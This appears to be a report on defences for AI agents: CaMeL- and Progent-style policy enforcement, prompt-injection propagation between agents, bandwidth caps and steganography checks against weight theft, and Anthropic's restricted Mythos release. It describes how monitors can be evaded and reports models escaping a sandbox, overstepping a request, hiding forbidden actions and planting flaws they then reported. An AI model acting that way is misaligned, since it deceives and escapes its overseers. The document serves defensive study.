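A plain list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their inputs, left 35.5% open. Narrowing the set of tools therefore achieves only part of what is possible, and the rest requires restricting their inputs. Auto mode did only slightly better than the plain list, but its figure is less comparable because the researchers could score it only on calls that its agent issued.

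Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the acting model read outside text but checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the work proceeds. Ordinary code checks each revision and applies it automatically if it only narrows the agent's access. If it widens access, someone must approve it. In the developers' tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with an approver that accepted every request. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval.

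CaMeL and Progent left similar amounts of access open, with a difference within the margin of error. On the rent task, however, CaMeL refused the correct change to 1,200 along with the incorrect ones, while Progent allowed the correct change but would also have let the agent set the rent to 0.01. Across all the tasks, CaMeL with Sonnet 5 refused 594 of the 1,432 calls that the agent was entitled to make, compared with 325 for Progent.

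CaMeL also fails some tasks because it commits to a program before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most failures. If a file shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its planner wrote in advance. A request such as "do everything on the list Alice emailed me" is especially difficult, because the actions are in the untrusted text.

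Better planning may reduce the drop in task completion under CaMeL, but the trend across models is weak. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several specialists, each running CaMeL without any policies. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 78.4% to 38.1%, while the stronger GPT-5.5's fell from 86.6% to 73.2%. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points and Claude Fable 5 lost about 21. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Sonnet 5 lost 21 tasks out of 97, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 lost four.

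The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the same GPT-4o agent completed 62.5% of tasks under one policy and 33.2% under another. In the small *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of approved payees cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. The operator of a real payments system would probably want a person to confirm that payment anyway.

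### Broad tools, tokens and approvals

CaMeL is easiest to use when each tool has one clear purpose. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a mouse click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. For this reason, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) left out policies when they applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and mouse. Their design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

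The planner also had to prepare for many possible screens. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. Attackers could exploit these fallbacks, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent follows a branch the planner wrote for real cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It adds no new instructions to the plan, so separating the two models doesn't prevent it.

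Designs of this kind also use more tokens, because the planner must write a whole program and the quarantined model must be called separately. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and developers pay for them. If a policy blocks a step near the end, the developer has already paid for the earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the program before it starts. For example, a company's security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Their software can find a plan that omits the approval and send it back for repair before any tool runs.

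Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison, with an agent that may do anything without approval, overstates how much usefulness a restricted agent loses. Many real products already require a person's approval before each consequential action. They counted only the tasks an agent could finish with no human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks on its own. FIDES, a Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, finished 50.1%, because it needed approval only for actions that its policies did not already permit. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given information about the policies, finished 59.1%.

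This is a good argument for the design where people would otherwise have to answer constant permission prompts. It is weaker where the prompts also catch the model's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a policy check can replace human approval for defending against attackers, but not for catching a model that has misunderstood the task.

### A planner with bad goals

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the planner is trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that all designs in this family trust the user, the planner and the tools, and distrust only outside data. A misaligned planner could write a program that emailed the budget file to a stranger, and the interpreter, working as designed, would run it.

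CaMeL treats everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted, so a misaligned quarantined model can do little more than a hostile document could. The design therefore contains this model whatever its goals are, but not the other model, which decides what to do.

Policies can still restrain a misaligned planner, depending on what they check. Many check where a value came from, which is appropriate when the threat is hostile text. In the system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, anything the planner writes directly into its program counts as trusted, including a recipient's address. Similarly, the rule that Kolluri and colleagues use for outgoing data allows a message if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. A misaligned planner could easily satisfy that rule, so policies that check the action itself are more useful here.

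| Policy | Does it bind a misaligned planner? | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's address must not come from untrusted text | No, because the planner can supply an address itself | Sending any document to anyone |
| The recipient must already have permission to read the document | Yes | Deleting the document, or sending permitted readers a false one |
| Payments may go only to listed payees | Yes | Paying the wrong person on the list, or the wrong amount |
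| No outside messages after opening confidential files | Yes, within one session | Spreading the steps over several sessions |
| A person must approve every deletion | Yes, if the person checks carefully | Deletions that look reasonable |

A model writes Progent's task-specific rules, and a misaligned model could make them too broad. Progent also accepts fixed rules written by people, which the model's rules cannot override. Only these fixed rules would be dependable against a misaligned model.

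Muruaga's experiment comes closest to a direct test. His system records an agent's actions outside the model and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the organisation. It also compares each action with the task the user declared at the start. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than waiting for an attack to fool the model. This simulates a model willing to do whatever the attacker wants.

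With the system, no attempts to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the type of attack. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries. The share of tasks completed also fell, by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

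Of the 609 inserted attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was of the same general kind as the user's task, so the system could not tell them apart. The other four were deletions that succeeded because no rule prohibited reading a file and then deleting it. On another benchmark, removing a single rule raised the success rate of data theft attacks from zero to 39.9%. Even with every rule active, 60.4% of the attacks meant to cause direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take.

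These results show that policies can limit an uncooperative model, but the inserted attacks were fixed in advance. A capable misaligned planner could learn from refusals and look for a harmful action that the rules allow. Muruaga also tried 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of the system, and the system blocked 23. The one that succeeded was spread over separate sessions, which the system does not connect. Since the same person designed the system and the attacks, an independent team might find more gaps.

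*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, gives examples of harm that can occur even when the policies are enforced correctly. In its AgentDojo tests, attackers could not send payments to strangers, but they did divert payments to the user's existing payees. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address named in the user's request, and the written policy did not forbid this.

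Some harm involves no suspicious tool call. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not protect against attacks that stay within the access a task needs, or against attacks on the text an agent produces. A misaligned planner could recommend the worse of two suppliers or leave a serious warning out of a summary without making any tool call that a policy would refuse.

One advantage of CaMeL against a misaligned planner is that the whole plan is written as a readable program, which a person or another program can inspect before the agent acts. An ordinary agent reveals its plan one action at a time. But the checker built by Nikolaou and colleagues sends its objections back to the planner, which helps an honest planner fix a mistake but could also show a dishonest one which plans will pass.

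### Whether the guarantee survives stronger models

Because a trained refusal is a tendency, an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it. A policy that checks whether a recipient is on a list of permitted readers gives the same result however persuasive the text or capable the model. In the breach formula, a correct check could keep *b* close to zero for one kind of action even as models improve.

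Training has improved as well. In the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, while all 949 failed against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks are too weak for GPT-5.5. The case for enforcement in code depends less on average results than on protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Whoever writes a policy must still list the outcomes to prevent. That list should be shorter and change less often than a list of every possible attack, but people can get it wrong, as Muruaga's missing deletion rule shows.

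The interpreter must also label data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe work by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. If untrusted text determines which of two values the program uses, the chosen value may keep a "trusted" label even though an outsider effectively picked it. Garby, Gordon and Sands also found that CaMeL could leak information through the pattern of its failures and retries, a modern example of Lampson's covert channels. The part of the guarantee that depends on avoiding such flaws, in the interpreter or the software beneath it, weakens as attackers improve.

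The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and hid an instruction in its database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send Julie a summary of some applicants on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The notification agent also sent the applicants' details to an outside email address.

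The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents that uses an untrusted source of data. To prevent this, they send instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across five models, the average rate of successful attacks was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the new rule. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. The new version extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it still misses the same indirect influences.

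## Anthropic's cap on data leaving the systems that hold its models

A language model is stored as a set of very large files containing its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. Anyone with these files and enough computers can run the model. Sandboxes, permission prompts and CaMeL's policies run on machines that the model's developer or user controls, so they don't restrict a copy running elsewhere.

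In May 2025 Anthropic announced an unusual protection for its model weights: a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A stolen copy of a model keeps the effects of its training, but the thief can retrain it, and Anthropic considers it likely that this is an easy way to remove the model's safeguards. If a misaligned model arranged the copying, its training had already failed.

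### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution. The security half of the standard consists of more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights.

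Most of the controls follow common industry practice, but Anthropic described the egress bandwidth controls as more experimental. These limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the model weights. The weights are so large that stealing them under a low cap takes a long time. A faster transfer shows up as unusual traffic, which security systems can block.

Anthropic called these first controls "preliminary" and gave no figure for the cap. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also promised to keep improving the controls, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

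Anthropic's standard lists only human threats, namely activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some of its own employees. It excludes states that target the company specifically, and insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request that access. A cap on outgoing data slows a model as much as it slows a human thief, but an AI agent working inside the company's infrastructure looks a lot like one of the excluded insiders.

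The cap also has to be beyond the model's reach. Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes under ASL-3, mainly in less sensitive files. If a model could help approve a change to the cap, the protection would depend on the model's goals again.

### How long a copy takes to leave

Transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, is 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

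A thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100 with little lasting damage, if the thief spends computing power restoring the model afterwards. At 10 megabits per second, 16-fold compression cuts the 9.3 days to 14 hours. 100-fold compression cuts it to 2.2 hours, which cancels the whole benefit of the lower cap. The evidence is firmer for the 16-fold figure, which comes from a small model that the researchers compressed, restored and tested. The 100-fold figure is partly an extrapolation to larger models.

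Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the benefit of the extra time. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 10%, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 38% of the time, and one who needs 14 hours about 94%. A cap therefore gives a company more time to detect a theft, but helps little if the company isn't monitoring for one.

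The defence they found most promising was a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. The mark might deter a company hoping to sell the model, but it works only after the theft and would do little about a copy that was already acting on its own.

### Rate multiplied by delay

The most that can leak is the permitted rate multiplied by the time until someone stops the transfer:

possible loss = rate × delay

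Two figures from OpenAI give a realistic range for the delay, although neither involved stolen weights. In September 2026, OpenAI staff took about 2.5 hours after an alert to stop an agent that had reached the internet (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds.

| Delay | Loss at 1 gigabit per second | Loss at 10 megabits per second |
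|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4.4 gigabytes | 44 megabytes |
| 15 minutes 35 seconds | 117 gigabytes | 1.2 gigabytes |
| 2.5 hours | 1,125 gigabytes | 11 gigabytes |

At the higher speed, a 2.5-hour response loses the entire terabyte. At the lower speed it loses about 1%.

The top row is too optimistic because the 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, not the first bad act. In the September case, the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The middle row assumes this person decided to act at once and the halt then took 35 seconds. Nearly all of that delay is detection, so a faster halt would hardly reduce the loss. The 2.5 hours also leave out the first 12 minutes.

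Cutting the cap tenfold reduces the loss as much as responding ten times faster, and the cap works even before anyone notices a problem. But it has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own allowance of 10 megabits per second, the attacker could take the terabyte in 80 seconds.

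### Checking answers for hidden data

A company cannot set the cap below what its customers use. A service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day averages about 93 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 megabits per second would block most of its answers. An attacker who controlled the server could, in principle, send out a terabyte of weights in a day through that traffic. Raw weights would be easy to spot, so the attacker would hide them in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography.

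Rinberg and colleagues propose that the company log every answer, regenerate a random sample of them on a trusted, isolated server and look for differences. A model produces text in tokens, choosing each one partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens.

Honest servers also differ slightly, because rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In the researchers' tests, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. An attacker can still hide data in those tokens, but much less of it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, theft is at least 200 times slower, so stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

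How much it helps to stretch a theft over 200 days depends on how the stolen model could be used. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen this slowly may have lost its commercial value by the time the copy is complete. But if the model can help someone build a weapon, the existence of better models doesn't make it less dangerous.

The false-alarm rate was 0.01%. If that rate applies to each token independently, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A service that checked a million such answers a day would have nearly 50,000 to investigate. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

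Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest way of doing so: raising an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. For each of the four models tested, this rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of harmless traffic streams within 250 answers. It also missed every attack by an opponent who did not know the seed.

Their alternative keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and rises when suspicious answers are more frequent than in honest traffic. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts, the model and the serving software stay the same as during calibration. No harmless stream set off the alarm, and the method caught every attacker who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

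An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties, where honest servers also disagree. The new method caught this attacker every time on Qwen3-32B when the attacker leaked 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attacker within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest copies of that model disagree more often. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, while a 20-character password would take about 5,300, or eleven answers of 500 tokens.

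The check has a larger gap when the model itself is misaligned. Rinberg and colleagues designed it for a tampered server, and it offers no defence if the model reveals the weights while running correctly. The trusted server would produce the same tokens, so the check would detect no mismatch. Permission scoping has to cover this case by denying the model access to its own weight files, which it doesn't need to answer users.

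### Caps on actions, spending and computing time

The same multiplication applies to anything an agent does repeatedly. If a purchasing agent may spend $500 a day and its owner checks the accounts once a week, it can waste at most $3,500 before the owner notices. Twenty such agents could waste up to $70,000, unless they share one budget.

| Cap | Harm that accumulates | Harm complete in a single act |
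|---|---|---|
| Outbound data | Copying weights or a customer database | Leaking one password |
| Actions per hour | Spam, or false entries in many records | One command that deletes a database |
| Spending | A long run of small purchases | Signing a contract that falls due later |
| Computing time | A long search for a way out of a sandbox | Damage in the first minute |

A cap does almost nothing about the right-hand column. At 10 megabits per second, a password leaves in about 16 millionths of a second. Whoever receives it may then be able to do a lot of damage from outside, where the cap doesn't apply.

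Rate limits can slow some harmful acts that would otherwise take one step, if the system splits them into smaller steps. Replit's agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives at once. If its only tool had removed one record at a time, with a limit of ten an hour, deleting them all would have taken about five days. This is a reason to combine rate limits with narrow tool access. When an act can't be split, as with leaking a password, the system can still withhold access, require someone's approval or make the result reversible. Anthropic requires approval when its own employees need access to the model weights. The employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's agreement, and the permission is temporary.

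Caps on computing time are the most likely of the four to weaken as models improve. The long-running model at OpenAI needed an hour to get past its sandbox, so a half-hour limit would have stopped that attempt, but a more capable model might need only ten minutes. By contrast, a more capable model could get more data through a 10-megabit connection only by compressing the data or finding a way around the cap.

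### The cost to legitimate work

A bandwidth cap also slows the company's own transfers. Developers have to copy weights to the data centres that serve their customers, and at 10 megabits per second each terabyte would take 9.3 days. They therefore need faster routes for approved transfers, and a thief might be able to use any of those routes to steal the weights. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among the work still to do.

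Anthropic did not say what the cap cost, but it mentioned one benefit. To set the limits, its engineers had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Air-gapping would cost more, and it can protect only stored copies and internal work, because a server that answers customers needs a connection to them.

Output checks need a second, isolated set of machines. The trusted server can process all of an answer's tokens in parallel, so re-running an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it. If each check took a fifth of the computing used to generate the answer, checking a tenth of answers would add about 2% to a company's computing. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down users or machines in proportion to the suspicious tokens they produce. This would leave most customers unaffected, but an honest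 one may occasionally get slower service.

Caps on actions and computing time interfere most with the tasks where agents are most useful. A limit of twenty messages an hour barely restricts an email assistant on an ordinary day, but a half-hour time limit rules out the day-long tasks that companies now buy agents to do. OpenAI reported that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, though those standards cover far more than rate limits.

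## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A bandwidth cap makes a model's weights harder to steal, while segmented deployment controls who may use the model through the developer's own service. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could use the model to defend software against attack.

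### Who received the model, and why

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, mainly finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

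Anthropic restricted the release because the model was skilled at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Within a few weeks Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic expected other models to have it before long. It wanted to give defenders a head start, and it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release.

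*System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to restrict the model's release. It also describes classifiers that monitored how partners used the model. They flagged activities ranging from writing computer worms, which is almost never innocent, to searching for vulnerabilities, which usually is. The classifiers did not block anything, because that would have hindered defenders. Partners therefore had fewer limits on the model's output than the public would have, and Anthropic relied on having chosen them carefully.

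### Misaligned behaviour before the release

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people tend to supervise it less.

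Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. They saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a sandbox and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations belonging to every other user, despite a warning to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

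When asked to find vulnerabilities, early versions of the model occasionally inserted flaws into the software and then reported them as discoveries. These incidents were especially relevant to Glasswing, though Anthropic saw them only inside sandboxes, never in software that anyone was using.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company adjusted the training several times in response and saw no comparably severe misbehaviour in the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Outside partners reported no serious incidents during a small pilot, but that is weak evidence because behaviour this rare probably wouldn't appear in one.

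The incidents also support the idea that a limit too tight for the task can raise *a* in the breach formula. The model tried to get around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, most often when it lacked access that its task required or when a fault stopped it from working.

### Misuse and misalignment

Restricted release works mainly against misuse, meaning harm that people do with the model on purpose. A criminal with no account cannot use the model, however cleverly they word a request. They might still steal a partner's account, so Anthropic required later partners to meet security standards before getting access.

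A misaligned model can do harm without a malicious user. A restricted release reduces this risk mainly because the model runs less often and in fewer kinds of settings. Suppose the public would run a model 10 million times, and selected partners and the developer's own staff would each run it 100,000 times. With one expected breach per 100,000 runs, a public release leads to about 101 breaches and a restricted one to about two. One of those two happens inside the developer, where the restriction changes nothing and the model often has the most privileged access.

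Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how much risk stays inside the company. Because Mythos Preview was not on general release, Anthropic left out any risk that depended on external use. It still had six to assess:

- doing poor work on safety research across the board
- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding flaws in code that could help later models
- tampering with the training data of later models
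- copying its own weights out of the company
- running inside the company without authorisation

Anthropic was using the model for research, training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the things on the list. Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on limited access alone to rule out any of them. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", based on its alignment tests, monitoring and security. Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that involved newer Mythos models. These also happened in its own testing.

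Anthropic staged the internal release. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model as an agent, while other staff ran about a dozen quick checks. The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once more staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic noted that this was partly because keeping the group small limited the variety of situations in which the model was tested. Project Glasswing has the same drawback, because a developer learns less about a model's rare behaviour from a narrow release, even though the model has fewer chances to do harm.

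The remaining settings can also have very high stakes. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its new partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. Many partners were using the model to write software patches, so a bad patch could spread widely. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the comparison with a mountain guide, because a client can choose not to climb. It instead compares the public to passengers on a plane with AI as the engine. This comparison seems better for people who depend on a partner's software and had no say in how the partner maintains it.

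### How access widened

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200. A week later it published a system card for two new models. Mythos 5 was for vetted partners, while Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked or limited its work in risky areas so that Anthropic could offer it more broadly. The US government then used export controls to suspend all access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

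In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised access into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. The original Glasswing members moved to the highest.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
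| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Most of the conditions, such as identity checks, background checks and stronger logins, concern people and accounts. But the upper two tiers require controls on outgoing network traffic. If these controls cover the machines where the model works, they also limit what a misaligned model could contact.

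The newest version, Mythos 5.2, costs about a third of what Mythos Preview did. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In April, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, but now it withholds only the version with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI had used that arrangement since the spring. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders get fewer refusals. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, not more skilled. For example, GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refuses to produce a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw, but it will produce one for verified defenders. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the demonstration on a live system.

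OpenAI's approach shuts out fewer people, but it depends on the safeguards recognising dangerous requests, because the public model already has the skill. It also does less about misalignment, because the public can put the model to work wherever they find a use for it, and the specialised version is trained to refuse less.

### Disputes over who gets access

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview then. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access in the June expansion, two months after the first partners did.

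Verification still favours established defenders. A small security firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. These rules make it harder for a criminal to pose as a security firm, but they can also exclude skilled testers whose firms are less than a year old.

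Defenders outside the programme still had useful tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that customers had used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that this product had begun to run on Mythos 5, with a person approving each change. This is a form of narrow tool access, since customers benefit from the model's skill but cannot give it arbitrary tasks.

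The restriction also delayed benefits unrelated to hacking. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's best at the time for programming and research. Because of a risk that came from other users, scientists and ordinary software companies had to wait about two months for a model of this class, until Fable 5 was released. The export controls then interrupted access to Fable 5.

Another objection is that a private company decided who would gain an advantage. Three of the launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have helped them against smaller competitors. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work. So far the US government has gained more influence than any independent body and now helps to review every application for the highest tier. The Batch's *Kimi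 K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* is sceptical of the developers' motives, noting that a few portray open models as dangerous and their own as the defence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view, but the vulnerabilities were real, and software maintainers have confirmed and fixed many of them.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricted release works only until someone else offers a model with the same skill and no restrictions. The clearest case is an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it themselves. Its developer can then no longer monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw it.

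Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models first reached an open-weight model's current score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with its own hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also compares general benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

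| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best model |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |

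If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview's hacking skill between early October and early November 2026. That date is uncertain because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at attack tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with those tasks.

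Competing closed models can shorten the head start further. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and AISI named it and Mythos Preview as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Defenders outside Glasswing could use GPT-5.5, but so could anyone who found a way past its safeguards.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models leaves little reason to debate restricting Mythos. That goes too far if defenders use the delay well, but the evidence that they do is mixed. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had been patched. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so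 the share of flaws patched was likely to rise.

The normal disclosure process also uses up much of a six-month lead. Researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, to give developers time to fix it. If a partner finds a flaw four months into the lead, those 90 days end about a month after an open-weight model could have found the same flaw. Users then take time to install the finished patch. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

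A developer can restrict each new model, as Anthropic has done from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. If the lag before everyone has access to similar capabilities stays constant, defenders keep the same lead while the skill available to everyone keeps rising. Restricting any one model therefore becomes less useful over time, even if nobody gets past the access controls.

### Removing the skill from an open model

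Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried a limit that stays with a model after people download it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot released the weights in November 2026.

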